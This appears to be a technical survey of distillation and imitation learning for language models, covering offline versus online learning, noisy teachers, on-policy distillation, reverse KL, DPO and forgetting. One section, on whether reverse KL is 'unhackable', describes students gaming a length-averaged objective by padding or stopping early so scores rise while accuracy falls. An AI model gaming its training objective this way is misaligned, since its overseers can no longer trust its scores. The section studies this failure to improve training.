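Simple values are useful only if the student can learn from them, and the paper proves that learning from them requires interaction. The table shows when a student can learn efficiently in problems with more than one step. Learning is efficient if the number of samples needed grows moderately with the horizon and only logarithmically with the number of candidate functions.

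| What the student can represent | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function only | No | No |
| The teacher's value function | No | Yes |
| The teacher's policy | Yes | Yes |

The first row does not apply to text. It depends on the effects of the student's actions being unknown, but the text that results when a language model adds a token is always known.

Values alone are not enough offline. Suppose the teacher can do equally well by starting with action A or action B, but always takes A. After B, only one of the next two actions earns the reward, and the teacher knows which. The demonstrations never show what to do after B. A student that bases its choices only on values has no reason to prefer A, so it takes B half the time and then has to guess. The paper gives a two-step problem in which offline methods that derive their policies from values in this way lose at least a quarter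 of a unit of reward on average, however many demonstrations there are. An online student that takes B can ask the teacher what to do next.

OVI, the paper's online algorithm, trains the student one step, or layer, at a time and repeatedly shifts it towards actions with high estimated value. The policy for each step starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. Each update multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and η sets the size of the update, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The final policy for that step is the average of the policies produced along the way.

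Changing a policy normally changes the states it visits, and so changes the data for judging the next update. Working in layers solves this problem because the states at step h depend only on choices made at earlier steps. Once the policies for those steps are fixed, the policy for step h can improve without changing the states it is judged on.

The control tests in which OVI outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger for small students used a simplified version of OVI, with one policy for all steps. The tests also included SPOIL, an offline method based on values, which generally deteriorated faster than OVI as the student shrank. Neither interaction alone (DAgger) nor values alone (SPOIL) matched OVI, which uses both. In a separate artificial problem, OVI's return quickly approached the teacher's while its total variation distance from the teacher stayed constant. DAgger reduced this distance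 but took longer to reach the same return.

This is the clearest evidence that interaction can help a student too small to copy its teacher, but it concerns a different algorithm from the one developers use for language models. On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger in that it does not learn a value function.

The paper considers how OVI would apply to a language model that writes out its reasoning. A value function for partial solutions resembles a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. OVI would use the value function to choose each token in turn, which avoids searching over all possible responses. An earlier method needed that search but only had to represent the reward for complete responses, a weaker requirement. The researchers have not tested OVI on language models and leave open whether it would work for distilling them.

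## What changes when the teacher's feedback is wrong?

If a teacher makes occasional mistakes that the student should not copy, learning from a fixed set of demonstrations can require far more of them. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds for such a teacher, but it only ensures that the student comes close to the teacher, including its mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study the harder goal of matching the policy the teacher would follow without its mistakes. They prove that interacting with the teacher can avoid the need for an exponential number of demonstrations, and propose this as a reason on-policy distillation often beats SFT.

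### A good policy with noise added

In their model, the teacher follows a clean policy T most of the time, but at each token it draws from a noise distribution ν with probability η:

T_η(a | s) = (1 − η) × T(a | s) + η × ν(a | s).

The noise could represent typos in human text or the mistakes of a model that is still learning. The student receives feedback only from T_η but has to match the return of T.

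Suppose η is 0.01 and every response has 1,000 tokens. Since 0.99^1,000 is about 0.000043, only about one demonstration in 23,000 is free of noise. In the worst case, a single noisy token makes the rest of a response uninformative, as when a wrong intermediate result makes all the later arithmetic meaningless. The student then needs a noise-free demonstration to learn how the clean policy finishes a response.

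Online learning avoids this because the student writes the text rather than the teacher, so a wrong label at token 10 does not change what comes next. Once the student has learned the first 998 tokens, it can reach token 999 by itself and get a label there that is still right about 99% of the time.

The main offline result assumes that the student knows both η and ν. It can then add the noise to every candidate policy and choose the one whose noisy version makes the demonstrations most probable. This brings the student's noisy version close to the noisy teacher, but two clean policies can be much further apart than their noisy versions. The squared Hellinger distance between the student and the clean policy is at most of order

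(1 + ηκ) × (1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

κ limits how much more probable a token can be under the noise than under the policies that use it. It equals 1 if those policies are deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. This growth matters only when η is not small compared with 1/H. With η = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the exponential factor is 1.1.

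For a clean policy that chooses at random, and with no limit on κ, the online advantage also appears only when H is large. To reach a distance of ε, the online method needs on the order of H²/(1 − η)² · log|Π|/ε² rounds. The offline bound replaces H²/(1 − η)² with ((1 − η)^−H − 1)/(η(1 − η)). At η = 0.01, these two factors are as follows:

| Tokens | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
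| 2,000 | 54 billion | 4.1 million |

The bounds leave out constants, so the difference at 1,000 tokens means little. At 2,000 tokens, it is enormous.

### When the noise is unknown

Developers rarely know how often a teacher errs or what its errors look like. Without further assumptions, a student cannot distinguish the teacher's mistakes from its correct outputs. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the clean policy is deterministic and that the noise gives no single token a probability above ρ. They also need an upper limit α on the noise rate, with α(1 + ρ) < 1.

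These conditions make the clean token the teacher's most probable token in every state. It has probability at least 1 − η, while any other token has at most ηρ. An online student then needs a number of rounds of order

log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²),

which does not depend on H. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the noise multiplies the requirement by only 1.6.

Under the same conditions, a simpler remedy is to have the teacher always write its most probable token. If that token is always the clean one, the demonstrations are clean and offline learning works again. A developer who runs the teacher can generate training text this way, so the exponential penalty applies mainly when only sampled text is available, as with human writing or stored responses from a closed model.

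### The proposed loss and its tests

Sriraman and colleagues call their method NAIL. The main change its practical version makes to on-policy distillation is that the student writes its training text greedily, taking its most probable token each time instead of sampling. This keeps the student's own random choices from leading it into states where the teacher's feedback is useless. At each position in the text, training compares the student's full next-token distribution with the noisy teacher's, using KL divergence in either direction.

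The theory adds the known noise to the student before this comparison, but the experiments skip that step, so the trained student still learns to copy the teacher's noise in its probabilities. Its output avoids the noise only when it decodes greedily.

One test was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out each running total. The teacher and students were single-layer transformers. At η = 0.2, only about 0.3% of the demonstrations contained no wrong total, and the teacher's tokens were random after the first wrong total. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation failed even with 3 million examples.

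With η = 0, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests. Ordinary on-policy distillation with forward KL stayed near chance because, in this test, the teacher gives random feedback after any error by the student, even at η = 0. A student that generates its own text makes errors early in training, so it gets little useful feedback.

The other test used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and a 270-million-parameter student that began at 9% accuracy. The clean policy was the teacher sampled at temperature 1, which had 60% accuracy, and the noisy policy was the same teacher sampled at temperature 4, which had 0%.

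| Training | Clean teacher | Noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Well below the online methods | 0% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | About 40% with forward KL, slightly less with reverse KL | 0% |
| NAIL | About 40% with forward KL, slightly less with reverse KL | Above 9% |

NAIL's result with noisy feedback is certain only for the reverse KL version. The paper's appendix reports that both versions outperformed the untrained student, but its main text reports this only for reverse KL. The noise also came from a temperature of 4, which a developer would remove by lowering the temperature.

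These tests are better evidence for the new loss than for the proposed explanation. With a noisy teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation and behaviour cloning both failed on both tasks, so this kind of noise cannot explain why on-policy distillation does well in practice. On-policy distillation clearly beat behaviour cloning only on GSM8K with the clean teacher. The student there was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification could be the cause.

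### Does on-policy distillation help when the architectures match?

A teacher trained with reinforcement learning often has the same architecture as its student, so the student can represent it. Sriraman and colleagues take it as given that on-policy distillation still beats SFT in this case, citing Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines. Misspecification does not seem to explain this advantage, so they looked to noise as an explanation.

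Neither source shows this. Agarwal and colleagues used student models much smaller than their teacher, and Thinking Machines compared its same-architecture student only with reinforcement learning. Its comparison with SFT used a different teacher for each method.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods in this case and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. Their result is consistent with the clean addition test, in which the student had the same design as the teacher and learned fastest with behaviour cloning.

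The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different goals. Zhang and colleagues tested whether SFT could match the teacher, mistakes included, while the noisy-teacher theory is about whether a student can outperform its teacher by leaving out the mistakes. Reinforcement learning may also have left Zhang and colleagues' teachers with so little noise per token that the exponential penalty never appeared.

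An experiment could test whether noise explains the advantage by adding noise to the teacher in Zhang and colleagues' setup at known rates η, from far below 1/H to well above it. It would train students with SFT, ordinary on-policy distillation and NAIL on the same prompts, and test each student with both greedy decoding and sampling. If noise is the explanation, SFT should keep up at low rates and fall behind once ηH passes about 1. If SFT falls behind with no added noise, the teacher may already be noisy. Fine-tuning another student on the teacher's greedy text would help check this, because it should close the gap if spread-out noise is the cause.

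### How training can keep a bad student

Online methods have weaknesses even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that many common online objectives can get stuck on a bad student. These objectives score each candidate on text that earlier students wrote, even if the candidate would rarely write such text itself.

For example, suppose the first token is "a" or "b", the teacher writes "a" 99% of the time, and training can choose between only two students.

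- The good student writes "a" 99.9% of the time and then matches the teacher perfectly. After "b", its continuation has a reverse KL of 10 from the teacher's.
- The bad student always writes "b" and then matches the teacher perfectly.

| Student | Loss on the bad student's text | True reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10.0 | 0.017 |
| Bad | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If training starts with the bad student, all the text begins with "b". The good student then looks worse on that text, although its true reverse KL is about 270 times smaller. Each new round produces more text beginning with "b", so training keeps choosing the bad student. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL, a mixture of the two, or a clipped loss does not remove the problem in general.

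Liu and colleagues' solution gives less weight to text that the candidate would rarely write. For each beginning of a response, the weight is

min(1, probability under the candidate / probability under the student that wrote it).

In the example, the weight of the good student's loss after "b" falls from 1 to 0.001. The method also limits the total loss from any one response to 1. It then keeps a probability for each candidate, lowers it as that candidate's losses accumulate, and uses these probabilities to choose which candidate writes the next response.

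With n responses, the final student's reverse KL is at most of order B × (the smallest available reverse KL + log(|Π|/δ)/n). B limits how much of a student's mismatch can come from a few very bad responses, and it may grow with response length. A version of the bound for squared Hellinger distance replaces B with a constant. Online learning can therefore avoid the factor of H that Rohatgi and colleagues found for methods that fit the steps in order.

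The method has to compare every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network, and Liu and colleagues have not tested a practical version. Their counterexample also assumes that no available student does well after both "a" and "b", but a larger network might learn both.

### What one token's probability leaves out

The simplest form of on-policy distillation uses only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Liu and colleagues prove that this can require many more responses than using the teacher's full distribution, even if the student can represent the teacher.

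Suppose the teacher gives one of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others. A student that tries a wrong token learns that the teacher gave it a probability of about 0.0001, but not which token would have been better. Finding the teacher's most likely token by trying one at a time takes about 500 attempts on average. The teacher's full distribution identifies that token immediately, and a single token sampled from the teacher will match it nine times out of ten.

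The general lower bound is larger than the full-feedback requirement by a factor of up to

m = min(number of tokens, |Π|, e^b),

leaving out logarithms. Here e^b is the largest allowed ratio between the probability a student gives a response and the probability the teacher gives it. Offline learning does not pay this price, because the teacher's own text already shows what it prefers. Under the same limit on the ratio, a student trained on teacher-written text needs about as few responses when it sees one probability per token as when it sees them all. This holds even though the goal is reverse KL, which averages over the student's text.

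In practice, one probability per token can work well. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared this with using the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens and found similar accuracy. Only the version that used the single most probable token was clearly worse.

The teacher in that test was the student after reinforcement learning, so the two models were already similar. Tokens that ranked among the top 16 for both models carried 97–99% of the probability. The student therefore seldom had to search for the teacher's preferred token, which is why the lower bound is so large. A student whose predictions differ greatly from the teacher's could still need a long search.

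### When one of several teachers is wrong

Reverse KL combines several teachers by a geometric mean, so one teacher's error can outweigh another's knowledge. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers teachers with different weights. In that case, the geometric mean raises each teacher's probability to the power of its weight before multiplying, while forward KL gives a weighted average.

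Suppose an expert has weight 0.9 and gives the right answer probability 0.99. A misleading teacher has weight 0.1 and gives it probability ε. With only one wrong answer, the student that minimises reverse KL has

odds of the right answer = (0.99/0.01)^0.9 × (ε/(1 − ε))^0.1.

| Misleading teacher's probability for the right answer | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
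| 10⁻⁶ | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Under forward KL, the right answer's probability can't fall below the expert's contribution of 0.9 × 0.99. Under reverse KL, a misleading teacher with a tenth of the weight can push that probability close to zero. Odds as low as 10⁻¹⁸ are plausible for a whole response. This happens if the misleading teacher makes each of 18 tokens in the right answer ten times less probable than its counterpart in the wrong one.

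Reverse KL does better if the second teacher is merely uninformative. With ten possible answers and a second teacher that gives them all equal probability, the student is right 98% of the time under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. Di and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be why on-policy distillation causes less forgetting than SFT. The advantage requires a confident expert, and in this example forward KL does better if the expert gives the right answer a probability below about 0.76.

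Under reverse KL, a faulty teacher can also do more harm as responses get longer. Suppose the expert begins correctly with "a" 99% of the time and then continues almost deterministically. After "b", it chooses every token by a coin flip. The second teacher, again with weight 0.1, chooses every token by a coin flip from the start. Under reverse KL, the best student begins with "a" 98% of the time if the response is one token long, 85% at 40 tokens and only 11% at 100. This happens because raising the expert's probabilities to the power 0.9 increases the relative weight of improbable responses, and there are many more of these after "b". Under forward KL, the best student begins with "a" 94% of the time at every length.

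This reversal occurs only with the exact reverse KL for whole responses. A common simplification gives each token no credit for later ones, so it would keep the first token at 98% here.

These problems can arise even if only one specialist scores each prompt. Di and colleagues point out that penalizing the student for moving away from its initial version makes that version act as another teacher.

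### Teachers whose reasoning does not fit the student

On-policy distillation sometimes fails even when the teacher scores higher than the student. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, made from the student by reinforcement learning. The other was the 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, which did slightly better than JustRL-1.5B on maths tests. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL-1.5B but did not improve at all with the larger teacher.

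They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. Learning from the larger model, which still scored slightly higher, reduced the student's accuracy to about its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. The student was evidently copying how the teachers reasoned, and the larger model's higher score did not mean that the student could learn anything new from it.

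Li and colleagues measured how compatible a student and teacher are by the share of most probable tokens the two models had in common on the student's text. This share rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but hardly moved in failed ones. Fine-tuning a student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation raised both the initial overlap and the final accuracy.

Both teachers gave correct responses higher average scores than incorrect ones, about equally reliably, so the unsuccessful teacher's scores were not simply wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's corrections at different positions pushed the student's weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this.

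Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, examined similar pairs at two sizes. The successful and stalled runs differed in how well the gradients from different positions agreed, which fits the suggestion. The strongest corrections from teachers trained with reinforcement learning tended to fall on sentence openings and decisions about how to proceed, while those from the larger teachers fell more often on technical content such as digits and mathematical facts.

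### Unreliable scores on long student outputs

A teacher's feedback can also get worse as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000, it was only 2 points higher. Some decline is natural, since a longer beginning determines more of the answer, and responses this long may come from unusually hard problems. Even so, the usual argument for online learning assumes that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, and after 16,000 tokens the teacher mostly could not.

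Training had a similar limit. Maximum response lengths of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while 500 and 1,000 gave too little feedback. At 10,000 and 15,000, the student's overlap with the teacher fell sharply late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became much more random near the end of its responses, and this then spread towards the beginning.

Hong and colleagues describe how this problem can make itself worse. An update may teach a weak student to write "wait" and go back over its work, as its teacher does, without giving it the ability to find a better solution. The student then agrees more with the teacher at that token but writes longer and more confused text, and the teacher's next feedback is on that text.

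Their remedy, like Li and colleagues', is to train offline first. In tests with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, on-policy distillation alone could make the student's writing worse, but after enough offline training it substantially improved results on AIME problems. The offline stage could help even if it barely raised accuracy by itself, so a developer who judged it by its immediate score might end that stage too early.

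### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable by the teacher's standard. Learned reward models, by contrast, often give high scores to bad text. The claim is correct in one limited sense. If exact reverse KL reaches zero, the student and teacher are the same policy, and the student has nothing left to exploit. Training can still fail because the teacher's standard may be wrong and because reverse KL is only estimated.

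*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* gives an example of a teacher with wrong preferences. It measures whether a teacher's average score per token is higher for the student's correct responses than for its incorrect ones. The most capable of four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained further by reinforcement learning, persistently scored the incorrect responses higher, and its student stayed at around 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way also gave misleading scores at first, but its scores improved during training and it produced the best student.

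The same paper shows students improving their scores while their accuracy falls, which it calls length exploitation. This happens because the objective averages the teacher's scores over the tokens in a response, so a student can raise the average by changing the response's length.

- **Padding.** Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average score of −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens on which the student and teacher agree changes the average to −0.05. In one run, responses grew until they were cut off before reaching an answer.
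- **Stopping early.** A student can write a conventional opening that the teacher finds probable, then end the response before the difficult reasoning begins. This happened with a teacher the same size as the student, so a large difference in size is not necessary.

Exact reverse KL for whole responses would not reward either trick. It adds up the mismatch at every position, so padding can never reduce the total. It also includes the end-of-sequence token, to which a good teacher would assign very low probability after only an opening. The tricks worked because the students were trained on a length-averaged estimate, which many training programs use. "Unhackable" is therefore too strong a word for on-policy distillation as developers practise it, and a rising score from the teacher does not show that the student is improving.

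Two simple changes, capping each token's score and compressing large scores on a logarithmic scale, made training more stable. The paper's first version said these changes eliminated length exploitation, while a later abstract says only that they "alleviate" it.

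## Where does imitation end and reinforcement learning begin?

No sharp line separates the objectives of imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model to imitate a policy that has an exact formula. On-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with a reward from the teacher, and SFT on responses that passed a filter raises a lower bound on expected reward. In practice the methods still differ, mainly in where the feedback comes from and how closely the training text matches what the current model would write.

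### Reward maximisation as imitation

Developers rarely maximise reward alone, because a model can drift into text that scores well but is otherwise poor. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model S₀, often the model they started from:

J(S) = average reward of the student's responses − β × KL(S ‖ S₀).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this objective covers both rewards learned from human preferences and rewards from automatic checks, although the algorithms in use only approximate it.

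Now define a new policy G by reweighting the reference according to reward:

G(y | x) = S₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Three steps connect G to the objective.

1. Taking logarithms gives log G = log S₀ + r/β − log Z.
2. Putting this into the reverse KL gives KL(S ‖ G) = KL(S ‖ S₀) − (average reward)/β + log Z.
3. Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives J(S) = β log Z − β × KL(S ‖ G).

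Since Z does not depend on the student, maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to G. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and G as the resulting posterior.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and β is 1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
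| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × exp(reward) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| G, after dividing by 1.86 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Four possible students show the identity at work.

| Student's probabilities | Average reward | KL from reference | J | Reverse KL to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.27, 0.44, 0.29 (G) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
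| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.82 |

The last two columns add up to log 1.86, or 0.62, in every row. At this value of β, the best student still gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so less than 0.005% of the time, and answers 2 and 3 would keep their original ratio of 3 to 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best responses among those the reference supports. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero for every value of β.

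### Distillation with the teacher as the reward

Let the reward for a response be log T(y | x) − log S₀(y | x), which measures how much more probable the response is under the teacher than under the reference. With β = 1, the reference cancels out of the formula for G, leaving G = T. The objective becomes −KL(S ‖ T), which on-policy distillation maximises. The penalty is essential because a student that maximised log T(y | x) alone would always produce the teacher's most probable response.

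The link is closer still if the teacher was itself trained with KL-regularised reinforcement learning. If that training reached G, the teacher's log-ratio to its base model equals r/β − log Z. In the example, the three log-ratios are −0.62, 0.38 and 0.38, which are the original rewards minus 0.62. Distilling such a teacher into a copy of its base model therefore has the same solution as repeating the reinforcement learning. The two methods can still need very different amounts of training to reach it. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the copy received feedback on every token and learned far faster than its teacher had.

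A lower β would push the student past its teacher. With β = 0.5 in the example, the best student is right 88% of the time and the teacher 73%. But the student would exaggerate every change that training had made to the teacher, including any bad ones.

### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025) make the connection in the other direction in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a reference model S₀ writes many responses and developers keep only those that pass a check. We can assign a reward of 1 to each response that passes and 0 to each that fails.

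1. Let u = S(y | x)/S₀(y | x). The student's expected reward equals the average of u × r over the reference's responses, provided the student writes nothing the reference could never write.
2. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1.
3. Replacing u therefore gives

   expected reward ≥ constant + p × (average of log S(y | x) over the responses that passed),

   where p is the share of the reference's responses that pass.

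The average in step 3 is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on expected reward.

In the three-answer example, the filter removes answer 1. SFT on the rest gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The bound is then 0.85, and the true expected reward is 1. A student with probabilities of 0, 0.99 and 0.01 is also always right, but its bound is only 0.26. The bound is lower because this student rarely gives answer 3, even though answers 2 and 3 earn the same reward.

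The bound is exact when the student equals the reference and loosens as they diverge. If the student's starting model generated the responses, any rise in the bound above its starting value therefore guarantees a higher expected reward. If another model generated them, the bound may start far below the student's true reward, and raising it does not at first guarantee any improvement. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the accepted responses as the student changes. A model trained with their method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and did better than one trained with ordinary SFT on the same data.

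Developers can also repeat the process with fresh responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR and ReST, two methods that fine-tune a model on its own successful answers, as reward-weighted SFT. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that, in an idealised version, each round of selection and retraining increases the expected reward in proportion to the reward's variance. The expected reward eventually reaches its maximum. When all responses are equally good, the variance is zero and selection brings no improvement.

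Ordinary SFT can also be described as reinforcement learning if every demonstration is treated as having passed the filter. The reward is then 1 for everything the teacher wrote, so it adds no information about quality. Filtered SFT is reinforcement learning in a more useful sense because the filter can reject the teacher's mistakes.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which trains the student on a reward inferred from the teacher's demonstrations.

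GAIL, an older method, trains a second network to distinguish the teacher's text from the student's and uses that network's output as the student's reward. Training was hard to stabilise. Negative rewards could teach the student to end its response immediately, while positive rewards often led it to write until it hit the length limit.

The other method, IQLearn, needs no second network and can run on a fixed set of demonstrations. It treats the student's logits as values. Let Q(s, a) be the logit of token a in state s, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens. With s′ as the next state, the loss for one teacher token is

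−log S(a | s) + λ × (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))².

The bracket is the reward that the student's logits imply for this token. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

For example, suppose three tokens have logits 2, 0 and 0, and the teacher chose the one with logit 2. The student gives it a probability of 0.79. Adding 3 to all three logits leaves the probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged, but the IQLearn loss also compares the chosen token's logit with the next state's value, which links each token to what follows it. If V(s′) is 2 and γ is 1, the shift raises the implied reward from 0 to 3, which adds 9λ to the loss.

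The researchers fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, maths and translation. IQLearn slightly improved task performance and made responses more varied. The largest gain in the main translation test was for a PaLM 2 model, where IQLearn raised the BLEU score from 32.3 to 34.6 with λ chosen on separate development data. Each update of a T5 model took 4% to 44% longer with IQLearn than with SFT.

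Letting the student write some of the training text hardly improved these results. The translation score stayed at about 34.5, and accuracy on school maths barely rose, though diversity improved. The paper's explanation is that a language model can't return to an earlier state after a wrong token. In a small simulated maze, online training raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could go back, but the difference was within the noise when it couldn't.

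IQLearn may help mostly by preventing overfitting. Its benefit was larger on smaller datasets, and on the smallest summarisation sets SFT got worse with continued training while IQLearn did not. The paper also reports larger gains on longer outputs. This fits the idea that errors compound, but longer outputs also give a model more to overfit.

The inferred rewards correlate with quality, but more strongly in some tasks than in others. In the version that used some of the student's own text, their rank correlation with the standard score was about 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations. Their correlation with whether a maths answer was correct was only about 0.17, so a reward inferred from demonstrations is a weak substitute for checking the answer.

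### When the hidden reward matters

Several papers derive an implicit reward from training methods that are defined without one. The algebra is usually correct, but the importance of the result depends on what the new description allows developers to do.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning. The SFT gradient on a demonstration y* equals the policy gradient for a reward of 1/S(y* | x) on that exact response and 0 on every other response. A demonstration with probability 0.001 thus has a reward of 1,000. The paper argues that this limits how well SFT generalises. But the student would write that response only once in a thousand attempts, so the large reward and the small probability cancel. SFT never samples from the student, so it avoids the noise that such a reward would cause in reinforcement learning.

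The paper's remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. For a token with probability 0.01, this reduces the size of the gradient on its logit from 0.99 to about 0.01. The student therefore learns less from tokens to which it assigns low probability, which may help if they are matters of style and hurt if they contain new knowledge. The method beat SFT on several difficult tests, but Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that it is unstable on some other tasks. The identity also holds when SFT works well, so experiments like these are needed to determine whether the method works.

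*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) also derives SFT as a kind of reward learning, and concludes that SFT lacks a KL term to keep the student near its starting point. Its main practical advice is to lower the learning rate, which improved the models in its experiments, though developers could have tried that without the derivation.

With preference training, the identity does real work. Solving the formula for G for the reward gives

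r(x, y) = β log(G(y | x)/S₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this to learn from pairs of responses that people have ranked. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the three-answer example, the log-ratios of answers 2 and 1 differ by 1, so under the usual model of preferences people would choose answer 2 over answer 1 about 73% of the time. DPO adjusts the student until its log-ratios predict the recorded choices. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

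### Why use a reward model at all?

Reinforcement learning, which trains the student on its own responses with a reward model, takes more steps than DPO but usually does better. Yet Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy if training is exact, the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, and the best policies lie in the student's class. The reward model also cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it learned from, and neither can the responses it scores.

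They examined this gap by training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise posts. They trained the offline student with DPO on human comparisons. For the online student, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the student, and used DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both used the same settings, including the penalty for diverging from the reference model. GPT-4o preferred the online student's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes.

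| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give both the same number | Online still better |
| Online training exploits the judge | Compute the likelihood objective without GPT-4o | Online still better |
| Extra samples make training easier | Nearly triple the online prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models profit more from varied data | Train on summaries from a single model | An online round still improved the offline student |

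Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that checking a summary is easier to learn than writing one. If the true reward is simple, a network can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. With unlimited data, reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO should disappear.

The summarisation results support the premise. A reward model much smaller than the student picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the student. Swamy and colleagues also tried two tasks where checking should be about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the online round raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the right order, the online round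 brought no improvement. An extra pass of offline training still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the student still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, and errors cannot build up over two words. The ROUGE-L reward model was not given the human summary it had to compare with, so it may have been poor, and almost any theory would predict that training on a poor reward model fails. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute their explanation.

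The puzzle also applies only when the reward comes from the same data as the offline training. A program that checks a new maths answer adds information missing from the demonstrations, as does a teacher that scores text the student has just written. On-policy distillation can therefore beat SFT on a fixed dataset even if checking text is no easier than writing it.

### Why does reinforcement learning forget less?

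Training on a new task can damage a model's other abilities. Two studies from 2025 found that SFT did more of this damage than reinforcement learning, although, as Lambert notes, one might expect it to do less because forward KL is mode-covering.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average drop in their accuracy on others. For SFT, they used only correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which compares several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The table gives the drop in percentage points, and a negative drop means that average accuracy on the other tasks improved.

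| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
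| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

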